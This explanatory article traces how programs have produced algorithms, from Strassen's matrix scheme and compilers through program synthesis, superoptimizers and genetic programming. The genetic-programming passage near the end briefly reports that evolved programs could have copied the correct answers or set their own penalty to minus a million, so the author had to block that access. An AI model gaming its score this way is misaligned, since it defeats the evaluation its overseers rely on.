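# Can artificial systems design new algorithms? From automatic programming to machine-found algorithms

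## What is an algorithm, and what would count as inventing one?

An algorithm is a finite procedure that solves every instance of a stated problem. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers that Euclid set down around 300 BC. For most of history, people both devised algorithms and carried them out by hand. Computers took over the second task in the middle of the twentieth century, and programmers soon began to automate part of writing programs as well. People continued to devise the algorithms themselves for much longer. Since 2022, AI developers have credited several of their systems with new algorithms, including faster ways to multiply matrices. Judging these claims requires some vocabulary from computer science and a clear view of how much people had done before the machine started.

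### Problem, specification, algorithm, program

Sorting is the problem of putting any finite list of numbers in increasing order. It has infinitely many instances, such as the list 3, 1, 2 or a bank's ten million account balances.

A specification describes what a program must achieve, but not how. For sorting, it has two parts. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and the output must contain exactly the numbers of the input, each as often as it occurred there. People easily forget the second part, but without it a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

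The specification does not include a method for sorting, and different algorithms, such as insertion sort and merge sort, can meet it. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and slides it into its place among those already in order, the way many card players arrange a hand. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the two sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front.

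A program is an algorithm written in a language that a machine can run. Merge sort in Python and merge sort in C are different programs that implement the same algorithm. A machine can therefore write a new program without inventing an algorithm, and most new software contains no new algorithm.

### Growth rates

Computer scientists compare algorithms by how the amount of computation they require grows with the size of the input. To sort a list of n numbers, insertion sort may need as many as n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Merge sort needs fewer than n log₂ n, where log₂ n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For a thousand numbers, insertion sort may need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. For a million numbers, the figures are about 500 billion and 20 million.

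Now suppose that a skilled programmer makes insertion sort a hundred times faster at every size. This improves the constant and moves the crossing point, but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Merge sort still overtakes insertion sort at a little over 2,000 numbers and is 250 times faster at a million. When running time grows like a power of n, that power is called the exponent, and an algorithm with a smaller exponent is faster at every size beyond some point, whatever the constants.

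The usual notation, O(n²), means that the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of n² once n is large enough. The notation omits the multiple by design, which can be misleading. If the multiple is enormous, the algorithm may overtake a rival whose step count grows faster only on inputs larger than any that will occur in practice. Computer scientists call such an algorithm galactic.

### Strassen's seven products

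The standard example of a better exponent comes from matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) counts it among the most frequent operations in computing. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get the entry in row i and column j of the product of A and B, one multiplies row i of A by column j of B term by term and adds the results. For two n by n matrices, each of the n² entries takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions (*Tensor Rank and Complexity*, 2020), so this method uses n³ multiplications in all, or eight for two 2 by 2 matrices.

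In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen published a way to do it with seven:

```
M1 = (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22)
M2 = (A21 + A22) B11
M3 = A11 (B12 − B22)
M4 = A22 (B21 − B11)
M5 = (A11 + A12) B22
M6 = (A21 − A11)(B11 + B12)
M7 = (A12 − A22)(B21 + B22)

C11 = M1 + M4 − M5 + M7
C12 = M3 + M5
C21 = M2 + M4
C22 = M1 − M2 + M3 + M6
```

Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out. The entry C12, for instance, expands to A11·B12 − A11·B22 + A11·B22 + A12·B22. The middle terms cancel, leaving A11·B12 + A12·B22, which matches the definition.

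Strassen's identity is a poor choice for multiplying matrices whose entries are single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four. It is useful because it also holds when the entries A11, B12 and the rest are themselves matrices. Swapping the order of two matrices generally changes their product, but the identity never relies on such a swap, since every product keeps the entries of A on the left and those of B on the right.

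One can therefore multiply two n by n matrices by cutting each into four blocks, computing seven products of half-size matrices, and treating each of those products the same way. After log₂ n halvings the blocks are single numbers, so the number of multiplications is 7^(log₂ n), which equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. With eight products the same recursion takes n³ multiplications, so the saving comes entirely from using one fewer product at each step. Matrices with 1,024 rows take ten halvings, which means 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

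The extra block additions require 18 times n²/4 additions of individual entries at the top level. One level down there are seven problems, each needing a quarter as many, so the total is 7/4 as large, and it grows by the same factor at every further level. The last level dominates the sum, which is therefore also proportional to n^2.81. Shmuel Winograd later found a version with 15 block additions, and other researchers have since cut the number to 12 by changing how they store the matrices. These versions improve the constant factor but leave the exponent unchanged. Splitting matrices into 2 by 2 blocks cannot lower the exponent further, because six products can never suffice. In practice, Strassen's method is faster from several hundred rows upwards, and software uses the schoolbook method for smaller blocks.

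### Tensor rank and the exponent ω

Researchers look for savings on larger blocks by rewriting matrix multiplication as a tensor, which here is a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2 by 2 matrices, the dimensions correspond to the four entries each of A, B and the result, so the table has 64 cells. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is one of the terms added to get its result entry. Eight cells hold 1, and the rest hold 0.

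Each multiplication in Strassen's scheme fills a table of the same shape. M2, for example, has coefficients 0, 0, 1, 1 for the entries of A (in the order 11, 12, 21, 22) and 1, 0, 0, 0 for those of B. Its coefficients in the result are 0, 0, 1, −1, because it is added in C21 and subtracted in C22. Each cell of the table is the product of one coefficient from each of the three lists. Tensors of this form have rank one, and the rank of any tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it; *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (2018) gives the formal definition. Tensor rank is therefore the smallest number of products needed to assemble the result, and for 2 by 2 matrices it is 7.

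Strassen's recursion works for any block size. A scheme that multiplies q by q matrices with r products yields an algorithm whose number of operations grows like n to the power log r / log q, as *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) notes. The best known scheme for 3 by 3 matrices that works on blocks uses 23 products and gives an exponent of about 2.85, which is worse than Strassen's. A scheme with 22 products would still be slightly worse, but one with 21 would be better, with an exponent of about 2.77.

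The limit of all such efforts is the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, define as the infimum of the powers τ for which the rank of n by n matrix multiplication grows no faster than n^τ. It is the smallest power that one can reach or come arbitrarily close to. This definition counts only multiplications, but *Fast matrix multiplication using coherent configurations* (2012) points out that ω is the same if one counts every arithmetic operation and allows every algebraic algorithm.

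ω is a property of the problem and belongs to no particular algorithm. It cannot lie below 2, because any method has to produce n² entries. Strassen showed that it is at most 2.81, later researchers had brought the bound to about 2.371 by 2024, and in October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a machine-generated proof of 9/4. A bound of this kind usually arrives as a theorem about tensors with no code attached. There is still a procedure inside it, since each manipulation of a tensor corresponds to steps of a calculation, but the procedures behind the record bounds are galactic.

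### Five cases

Claims that a machine has "designed an algorithm" cover very different achievements. One can grade these achievements by how much people left for the machine to find.

1. Translating a given algorithm. Somebody describes merge sort, and the machine writes it in C. The procedure is complete before the machine starts.
2. Assembling given parts. A programmer needs customer records in order of date, and a generator combines a ready-made sorting routine with a ready-made rule for comparing dates. The combination may be new, but people wrote every component.
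3. Finding a better instance inside a space people defined. People fix the form that a solution must take and a way to score it, and the machine looks for a good one. A search for 21 products that multiply 3 by 3 matrices would be of this kind.
4. Finding a better algorithm for a known problem. Here nobody has laid out where to look. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found that one can multiply two long numbers with three products of half-length numbers instead of four, which lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.585. Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, had conjectured that 2 was the best possible.
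5. Finding a technique that others reuse. The result matters less for the problem it first solved than for the later algorithms that people build with it.

Specialists themselves distinguish between finding an instance and finding a technique. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, divides work on ω into developing new frameworks for bounding it and discovering effective instances within them. Li finds both in Strassen's 1969 paper, which observed that any bound on the rank for a fixed size yields a bound on ω, and discovered that seven products suffice for size two. A program that starts from that observation today and finds seven products has found an instance within an existing framework, whereas Strassen also supplied the framework. The same seven products can therefore fall under different cases, depending on what the finder started with.

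The grades do not measure the size of the improvement either. In the 1980s Strassen introduced the laser method, a way to extract many separate matrix multiplications from powers of a single easy-to-compute tensor. Don Coppersmith and Winograd refined it and reached an exponent of 2.3755 in 1990. For more than three decades after that, Li writes, every improvement came from closer analysis of the same method on the same family of tensors, and together they changed only the third decimal place. Each improvement was a better algorithm for a known problem, but it relied on an older technique.

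### Four questions for any claim

Researchers disagree over what deserves the word "invention". Four questions can do much of the work without it.

The way to check a result depends on what it claims. An evaluator, a program that scores candidates automatically, can verify a finite identity such as Strassen's by comparing all 64 cells. A sorting program may pass a million tests and fail on the next list, so testing cannot prove it correct. Claims about growth rates cover all sizes, so they always need a proof. Experts can read the proof, or someone can formalise it for Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof. A person must still confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one the paper claims. Publication alone does not guarantee that a proof is correct. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) claims to prove that ω equals 2, and an OpenAI preprint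 of November 2026 claims to prove that it equals 9/4, so at least one of them is wrong.

One test of invention is whether the algorithm is absent from the earlier literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that tracks these problems, pointed out that the solutions were already in print. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it doesn't count as discovering the result. This test is harder to apply to language models, because they train on much of the published literature and nobody can easily trace what a given answer draws on.

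Schemes also differ in how general they are. One may work only for a single matrix size, or only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 1970 Abraham Waksman gave a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 46 products, three fewer than two rounds of Strassen's. But it assumes that factors can be swapped, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrix blocks, so it can't be applied recursively and gives no bound on ω.

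One way to judge whether a program invented an algorithm is to ask who supplied the problem, the representation, the evaluator and the idea. Imagine a program that searches for Strassen's identity with coefficients limited to −1, 0 and 1. People have chosen the problem, the representation as a sum of seven rank-one tensors, and the test of the 64 cells. The program must still find the coefficients. Each product has 12, so the seven together have 84, and 3⁸⁴ is about 10⁴⁰ possibilities, far too many to try one by one. But the program can only return a scheme of the kind that people asked for. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 were produced under looser conditions. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which told the model to resolve each problem even if it was "open".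 People chose those problems and wrote the prompt, but it is harder to establish where the ideas in the proofs came from. That takes a specialist who knows the earlier techniques well enough to recognise them in a new form.

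## What do automatic programming and template-based code generators do?

Automatic programming is any mechanism that produces a program from a higher-level description. The definition doesn't specify how much higher that level must be, and computer scientists have raised the requirement each time a new tool met it.

### From paper tape to specifications

In the 1940s programmers punched their own programs onto paper tape and fed the tape into computers. Saul Gorn, at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, wrote a paper that decade on whether automatic programming was feasible. He meant what programmers now call an assembler. The programmer would write a short code such as CLA, and the machine would punch the matching holes.

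In the 1950s the term "automatic programming" moved to compilers, which translate languages such as Fortran and ALGOL into machine instructions. Backus (1958) used it in *Automatic Programming* for the Fortran systems developed at IBM. Compilers had a strong economic case because the programmers at a computer centre in 1954 usually cost at least as much as the computer. Given the line `A = B*C + D`, a Fortran compiler chooses the instructions, registers and memory addresses. The programmer has already chosen the formula and, in a longer program, the loops, tests and order of the steps. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, from the research institute SRI, notes that assemblers and compilers took over many tasks but largely left "the actual design of algorithms" to people.

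Once compilers were widespread, the old meaning of "automatic programming" was too broad. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, noted that it included every operating system, debugger and text editor. He wanted either a narrower definition or a way to measure such systems, for instance by the efficiency of the resulting program and the amount of computing needed to produce it. Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, treated the compiler as only one of four parts. The other three acquire a high-level specification, establish that it is the one the user intended, and interactively translate it into something a compiler can handle. Feather, who worked on program transformation at the Information Sciences Institute in California, described this translation as proceeding "with human assistance".

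In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield. Automatic programming was one of the proposed remedies he examined. He traced the term from Gorn onwards and concluded that it had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. He reasoned that if the input describes an algorithm, then writing the input is programming, and if it doesn't, the resulting program is usually far too slow.

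Rich and Waters (1988), in *Automatic Programming*, were less dismissive, but they attributed almost all of the benefits to reusing the knowledge that the system contained. In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) criticized what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, in which an end user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement and a system that knows only about programming returns an efficient program. Such a system would serve end users directly, work in every domain and need no human help. Rich and Waters thought this combination impossible in practice because the system would have to be an expert in every domain. They found that every approach at the time gave up one of the three features.

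Their example of a cash machine shows why a brief requirement cannot be complete. "Check the customer's password" does not specify where the bank keeps the passwords, how it protects them from its own staff, how fast the check must be or what happens when the line to the central computer fails. Somebody has to fill these gaps, which takes knowledge of banking as well as programming.

### What goes in and what comes out

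Parser generators escape Parnas's dilemma by doing only one job. A parser is the part of a compiler that works out the structure of a text, for instance that 2 + 3 * 4 means 2 + (3 * 4). Yacc, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s, takes in a grammar such as this one:

```
expr : expr '+' term   | term
term : term '*' NUMBER | NUMBER
```

The first line defines an expression as either a shorter expression followed by a plus sign and a term, or a term alone. Yacc turns the grammar into a C program, which consists mainly of tables of numbers and a fixed loop that looks up each step in them as it reads the text. The parser is fast, with a running time proportional to the length of the text, because Yacc builds the tables using a simplified form of a general method that Donald Knuth published in 1965. The grammar can leave out the parsing algorithm because people had already built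 one into Yacc.

Model-driven generators produce code from a model, often a diagram, of the things an application deals with. Given a model in which a customer has a name and any number of orders, the generator produces database tables, class definitions and entry forms. Rich and Waters describe a related early tool, the screen painter, in which the user draws the layout of a data-entry screen and a generator writes the code that controls the terminal and queries the database. If the model lacks the rule for calculating a customer's discount, a programmer still has to write it.

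Krzysztof Czarnecki and Ulrich Eisenecker described a general scheme for such tools in their textbook *Generative Programming* (2000). It starts with a domain model, which describes a family of programs and how they may differ. For matrix software, the variable features might include the type of number, the shape of the matrix and whether most entries are zero. People then write reusable components, such as one storage format for full matrices and another that records only non-zero entries. Configuration rules supply defaults for features the user doesn't specify, reject impossible combinations such as a symmetric matrix with more rows than columns, and determine which components each feature requires. The generator takes the user's chosen features, applies the rules and returns the assembled program.

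The idea appeared before the textbook in *Software Construction Using Components*, a thesis on a prototype called Draco. The thesis reports a generated program of about 20 pages that drew on eight modelling domains. Draco could explain each object and operation in that program by reference to the specification. Generating a program this way counts as assembling given parts in the previous section's grading.

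Template metaprogramming uses an ordinary compiler as a code generator. A template in the language C++ is a piece of code with blanks for types or whole numbers, and the compiler writes out a separate copy for each set of values that the program uses. A template can refer to itself with a smaller number, so a programmer can make the compiler carry out whole calculations before the program runs. *A Fast Fourier Transform Compiler* (Frigo, 1999) lists Todd Veldhuizen's 1995 use of this technique among earlier ways of generating code for Fourier transforms.

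### A template for the dot product

The dot product is the calculation behind each entry of a matrix product: multiply two lists term by term and add the results. The usual program runs a loop:

```
s = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s = s + a[i]*b[i];
```

In every round the processor must also increase i, compare it with n and jump back. If the length never changes, a programmer can avoid this overhead by "unrolling" the loop, which means writing out every term. The following template, written in Python, emits an unrolled C function for any length from 1 upwards:

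```
def emit_dot(n):
    terms = [f"a[{i}]*b[{i}]" for i in range(n)]
    body = " + ".join(terms)
    return f"double dot{n}(double *a, double *b) {{ return {body}; }}"
```

For n = 4, the second line fills the blank `{i}` with 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, which yields four pieces of text. The third line joins them with plus signs, and the last wraps the sum in the outline of a C function. The output is:

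```
double dot4(double *a, double *b) { return a[0]*b[0] + a[1]*b[1] + a[2]*b[2] + a[3]*b[3]; }
```

This function performs four multiplications and three additions. The loop performs one more addition because it starts from zero, plus four increments and five comparisons. The generated code may well run faster, but the number of multiplications still equals the length of the lists.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
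|---|---|
| To compute a dot product | Person |
| To multiply matching entries and add the products from left to right | Person, in the template |
| To replace the loop with one long sum | Person, in the template |
| To use length 4 | Person, in the call |
| To write four terms, numbered 0 to 3 | Generator, by counting |
| Which registers and machine instructions to use | C compiler |

The template can also fail in cases its author didn't foresee. For n = 0, it emits `return ;`, which is not valid C for this function. The function should return 0, the dot product of two empty lists.

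A small change would let the generator choose between two versions of the code. Adding the products in pairs, as (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁) + (a₂b₂ + a₃b₃), allows some processors to do two additions at once, but the rounding is slightly different. The generator could emit both the original and the paired version, time them and keep the faster one. Its author would have written both options without knowing which was faster.

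### Searching among known factorisations

The FFTW library, whose name stands for "Fastest Fourier Transform in the West", works this way on a much larger scale. It computes the discrete Fourier transform, which converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies:

```
Y[k] = sum over j = 0, ..., n−1 of X[j] · w^(jk),   where w = e^(−2πi/n)
```

Applying this formula directly takes on the order of n² operations. If n = n₁n₂, one can compute n₂ transforms of size n₁, multiply the results by certain constants, and then compute n₁ transforms of size n₂. Splitting the smaller transforms in the same way reduces the number of operations to the order of n log n. James Cooley and John Tukey published this algorithm in 1965, though Carl Friedrich Gauss had known it by 1805.

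The algorithm leaves many choices open. A transform of size 30 can split into 2 × 15, 3 × 10 or 5 × 6, the parts can split again, and the program can process the pieces in different orders. Johnson and Frigo (2008) explain in *Implementing FFTs in Practice* how FFTW's planner chooses among these options. For the transform and each of its subproblems, the planner constructs a plan for each applicable step, times the plans on the user's machine and keeps the fastest. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially, it reuses the best plan for a subproblem wherever that subproblem recurs. This reuse can miss the fastest combination, since the speed of a step depends on what earlier steps left in the processor's fast memory.

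Timing does provide information that the library's designers could not write down in advance. Johnson and Frigo report that when FFTW instead estimates speed from a formula, the plans it selects are typically 20% slower than the timed ones for sizes up to about 8,000, and can be two or three times slower above about 65,000. On the machine they used, FFTW ran 5 to 40 times faster than a typical textbook program with a similar amount of arithmetic, while the lowest known operation count for sizes that are powers of two had fallen by about 25% since 1965. FFTW's advantage comes from fitting a known algorithm to the hardware, and the growth rate remains n log n.

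SPIRAL, a generator for signal-processing software, begins with algorithms written as matrix formulas. For example, it expresses a fast Fourier transform by factorising one full matrix into matrices that are mostly zeros. In *Program Synthesis for Performance*, Püschel (2011) divides the work into four parts: a special-purpose language captures the known algorithms, rewriting rules restructure the formulas, a compiler produces the code, and machine learning guides the choice among alternatives.

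Both systems find a better instance within a space that people defined. For large prime sizes, FFTW relies on two other published algorithms, by Charles Rader and Leo Bluestein. Without these and the Cooley–Tukey step, its planner could use only the n² method for large transforms, and timing the available methods would not produce the missing ones.

### What genfft "discovered"

FFTW's plans combine small programs called codelets, each of which computes a transform of one fixed size. A special-purpose compiler called genfft takes only the size as input and generates the codelet in C. The codelet for size 64 has about 2,400 lines, with 912 additions and 248 multiplications.

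The compiler first builds a graph of the calculation from a published algorithm. It then simplifies the graph by local rules, such as dropping multiplications by 1 and computing repeated expressions only once. Finally, it puts the operations into an order that makes good use of the processor's registers and writes them out as C code. Frigo chose the algorithms and wrote the rules, but he could not always predict their combined effect. One rule turns kx + ky into k(x + y), which can in principle increase the total number of operations. The rule never seemed to do so in the graphs he studied, and he did not fully understand why.

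In 1999 Frigo reported that genfft had "discovered" (his quotation marks) previously unknown algorithms. His main example is the transform of size 13, for which genfft starts from Rader's algorithm. Richard Tolimieri, Myoung An and Chao Lu had published a sophisticated version with 214 additions and 76 multiplications. The code from genfft needs 176 additions and 68 multiplications. Part of the saving comes from a pattern deep in the graph: a = x + y, b = x − y, c = a + b. If nothing else uses a and b, the simplifier can replace all three steps with c = 2x. People had overlooked this cancellation because the three steps are far apart in a long calculation.

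The record was for additions only, which is narrower than the word "discovered" may suggest. Frigo believed that 176 was the lowest known number of additions, but he also cited a program by Ivan Selesnick and Sidney Burrus with 188 additions and 40 multiplications. Their program uses 228 operations in total, against 244 for genfft's code.

In a second, more general example, the simplifier automatically removes redundant work from complex transforms of real numbers. About half the work in such a transform is redundant, and removing it by hand had once taken enough effort to merit a publication. When applied to Rader's algorithm, the simplifier produced versions for real data that Frigo had not seen in the literature. Frigo and Johnson later used the same approach in *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* to derive code for cosine and sine transforms.

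These results are also cases of finding a better instance inside a space that people defined. They pass the test of novelty, as far as Frigo knew the literature, and they are easy to check. A codelet only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so, apart from rounding errors, 26 test inputs are enough for size 13, one for each real and imaginary part. But each codelet works for only one size, and people supplied Rader's algorithm, the graph and every rewriting rule. Genfft's contribution was to apply these simple rules to hundreds of operations without missing a cancellation.

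## Can a program be derived from a statement of what it should do?

Genfft needs a published algorithm to start from. In program synthesis, the user supplies only a specification or some examples of correct behaviour, and the system must derive or search for a program that matches them. Researchers have worked on this since the 1960s, and their systems differ mainly in how much help they need from people to keep the search manageable.

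### Programs from proofs

Suppose one wants to prove that any pair of different numbers has a sorted version. A natural proof distinguishes two cases. If the first number is smaller, the pair is already sorted, and otherwise the swapped pair is. Anyone who follows this proof can also find the sorted pair, so the proof contains a program:

```
if first(x) < second(x) then x else (second(x), first(x))
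```

In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) obtained this program automatically. His system, QA3, took in a logical definition of a sorted pair and axioms describing the programming language Lisp. It then searched for a proof that every input has a correct output. It kept a placeholder for that output, which the proof steps filled in until it held the whole program. Splitting a proof into cases produces an `if`, and a proof by induction produces a recursive function, which calls itself on a smaller input.

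Sorting a list of any length was much harder. Green supplied the idea of a function that merges a single number into a sorted list. He also supplied the induction hypothesis, which was that the new function already sorts everything after the first element. QA3 still could not find the proof in a reasonable time. After Green rewrote the axioms, it produced this program:

```
sort(x) = if x is not empty then merge(first(x), sort(rest(x))) else x
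```

This is insertion sort. Its main idea lies in the division into merging and sorting, which, as Green acknowledged, the user had provided.

*Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, a tutorial by Manna and Waldinger (1992), states the general principle that the proof must be "sufficiently constructive" to indicate a method for finding the output. But different proofs of the same theorem yield different programs. A proof that splits the list in half yields merge sort, which is far faster on long lists, but the specification gives no reason to prefer it. To find a good algorithm, a system must therefore find a particular kind of proof, and early theorem provers had trouble finding any proof. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems* called their performance as program writers "unimpressive" compared with a human's.

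Manna and Waldinger (1980), in *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis*, combined several proof techniques in a single framework. A year later, in *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm*, they used this approach to derive a unification algorithm, which theorem provers use to match two formulas by filling in their variables. They did the derivation by hand, and John Alan Robinson had already published a unification algorithm in 1965.

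*KIDS* (Smith, 1990), the Kestrel Interactive Development System, lets the user pick a general strategy from a menu and then works out how it applies to the problem. The strategies include divide-and-conquer and backtracking, which extends a partial solution step by step and abandons it once it cannot succeed. Smith and Lowry (1990), in *Algorithm Theories and Design Tactics*, use the term "algorithm theory" for a formal description of the structure common to a class of algorithms, such as divide-and-conquer algorithms.

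Smith's main example is placing k queens on a k by k chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. A list of rows, one for each column, describes a placement; 3, 1, 4, 2 is a solution for four queens. The user defines the problem and supplies laws about it. One law is that when a queen is added in row a to a partial placement, the rows remain distinct exactly when they were distinct before and a was not among them. KIDS uses such laws to derive the test for abandoning a placement.

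The first program took about 60 minutes to find all 92 solutions for eight queens. KIDS then optimised it, for example by making it keep a running record of free rows and occupied diagonals, and the final version took less than a second. The derivation took about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent writing the definitions and laws. The user made 16 decisions, and KIDS applied hundreds of small rules.

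One of Smith's goals for KIDS was to derive the algorithms in standard graduate textbooks. He reports using it on more than fifty problems, including linear programming, for which it yielded a variant of the simplex algorithm. Kestrel Institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project* claims that military transport schedulers built with KIDS ran orders of magnitude faster than comparable hand-written programs. Westfold and Smith, in *Synthesis of efficient constraint-satisfaction programs*, attribute the speed to a compact way of representing sets of possible schedules, which shrinks the search. Both accounts come from the developers. If the claims are right, KIDS could produce faster programs than people had written by hand, but it relied on strategies that people had already formalised.

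### Searching through machine instructions

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) uses exhaustive search instead of strategies. It takes a short machine-code program and tries every sequence of chosen instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that behaves the same way. The result is the shortest equivalent program that those instructions allow.

Massalin's main example is the sign function, which returns −1, 0 or 1 for a negative number, zero or a positive number. A compiler turned it into nine instructions, and clever programmers could manage six. The superoptimizer needed four, with no comparisons or jumps. Its program makes use of the carry bit, in which the processor stores the overflow from one addition for use in the next:

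| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x, moving its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Set r to r − r − carry | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 0 |
| Negate x, with the carry; the carry becomes 1 unless x is zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Set r to r + r + carry | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 1 |

The first version of the superoptimizer used Boolean algebra to check equivalence. It could test about 40 programs per second, which was enough for programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then switched to running each candidate on a few inputs, beginning with −1000, 0 and 456. Almost all wrong programs fail such a test immediately, so the rate rose to 50,000 per second. Massalin inspected the programs that passed by hand.

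The superoptimizer took several hours to find programs of 12 instructions. With ten instructions to choose from, there are 10¹² sequences of that length, and testing them all would take about 230 days. The superoptimizer avoided most of these tests by skipping sequences that contain a piece with a known shorter equivalent, but search time still grows exponentially with length.

In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) gave up the guarantee of finding the best program in order to search among longer ones. Their system, STOKE, starts from compiled code and changes it at random. It scores each version by adding a penalty for wrong results to an estimate of the running time. The penalty counts the bits in which the outputs differ from those of the original program, so an almost correct version is penalized less than one that is far off.

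STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the total cost. It accepts a change that raises the cost by d with probability e^(−βd), where β is a constant. For β = 1 and d = 2, this is about 14%. Accepting some increases keeps the search from getting stuck at programs that no single change can improve. A theorem prover is too slow to check every version, so STOKE uses it only on the most promising ones. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) added machine learning to this search.

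STOKE's most striking result is a faster version of a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The standard compiler gcc split one large multiplication into four smaller ones and combined the results. STOKE used a processor instruction that does the whole multiplication at once. Its code was 1.6 times as fast as gcc's and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. A series of small local improvements could not have turned gcc's code into STOKE's.

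Schkufza and colleagues reasonably describe the result as a different algorithm at the level of machine instructions. But STOKE handles only code without loops, and the routine works on numbers of fixed size, so it has no growth rate to improve. Under the grading used earlier, both systems count as finding better instances inside a space that people defined. Massalin did notice that one two-instruction trick for extracting a number's sign appeared in several of the programs, and hoped to compile a list of such tricks for reuse.

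### Examples and counterexamples

Logical specifications are hard to write, and test cases can miss errors. Counterexample-guided synthesis deals with the second problem by using a checker to choose the test cases. One component generates a program that works on all the examples collected so far. The checker then searches for an input on which the program violates the specification, and any such input becomes a new example.

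A simple example is a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. The specification requires the result m to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The possible programs are `a`, `b`, `p + q`, and `if p < q then r else s`, where p, q, r and s each stand for a or b. This gives 2 + 4 + 16 = 22 programs, which the system tries in order.

| Proposed program | Counterexample from the checker | Why it fails |
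|---|---|---|
| a | a = 0, b = 1 | Returns 0, which is less than b |
| b | a = 1, b = 0 | Returns 0, which is less than a |
| a + b | a = 1, b = 1 | Returns 2, which is neither a nor b |
| if a < b then b else a | None | Correct |

In the last round, the checker has to prove that no counterexample exists. If a < b, the program returns b, the larger number. Otherwise it returns a, which is at least b. Three examples were therefore enough to find a program that is correct for infinitely many inputs.

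Practical systems replace the list of candidates with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. In Sketch, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues presented in 2006, the programmer writes an incomplete program and the system fills in the missing parts. The developers used it to complete the most complex part of an efficient implementation of the AES encryption standard in about an hour. The standard defined what the code had to compute, and the programmer supplied the form of the solution in the incomplete program.

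Inductive logic programming works from examples. It looks for a set of logical rules that covers the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and it may build these rules from background knowledge that the user provides. In 1990 Stephen Muggleton and Cao Feng's system GOLEM learned quicksort, a fast sorting algorithm. Its background knowledge included a rule for splitting a list into smaller and larger numbers and a rule for joining two lists. These are the main components of quicksort, so GOLEM only had to work out how to combine them.

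In *The Automatic Computer Scientist*, Cropper (2023) aims to speed up the discovery of algorithms and claims major advances over the previous five years. His system Metagol learns recursive programs, including sorting algorithms, using templates that restrict the form of the rules. It can also invent intermediate concepts, such as reversing a list, and use them in other programs. A later technique is guaranteed to find the most efficient program for a problem among those the system can express, so it can distinguish merge sort from permutation sort, which tries every possible order.

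Cropper's newer system, Popper, learns from failed attempts. Suppose it is searching for a rule that picks out the last element of a list and tries "any element of the list". This rule accepts 1 as the last element of 1, 2, 3, so Popper rejects it as too general, along with every rule that is more general still. If a rule misses a correct example, Popper rules out all the stricter ones. Cropper reports that it learns programs ten times larger than earlier systems could, and does so a hundred times faster. This is progress in search, but every algorithm he names was already known, so "algorithm discovery" here means recovering a known algorithm from examples of what it does.

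### Genetic programming

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in a 1992 book, starts with a population of random programs and scores each on a set of test cases. It then creates the next generation by randomly changing the better programs and swapping parts between them. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to propose the changes.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Automatic programming, an example*, shows a simple version with mutation but no exchange of parts. The author supplied the smallest and largest distances of nine planets from the Sun and scored programs by how well they predicted the length of each planet's year. He had to block access to the variables that held the correct answer and the penalty, because a program could otherwise have copied the answer or set its own penalty to minus a million.

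After several hours, the search produced twelve lines of nearly unreadable code. Commenters removed two superfluous operations and recognised the result as Kepler's third law, in which the length of the year is proportional to the 3/2 power of the average of the two distances. The author reported errors of about 1% or less for the planets, though one commenter could not reproduce his figures.

By 2003 Koza had counted 36 "human-competitive" results from genetic programming. He judged them only by the product, for instance by whether it matched a patented invention or a published result. In 21 cases the product duplicated or infringed an earlier patent, and in two others Koza considered the invention new and patentable. Most of the patent cases were electrical circuits or controllers, which are designs rather than algorithms.

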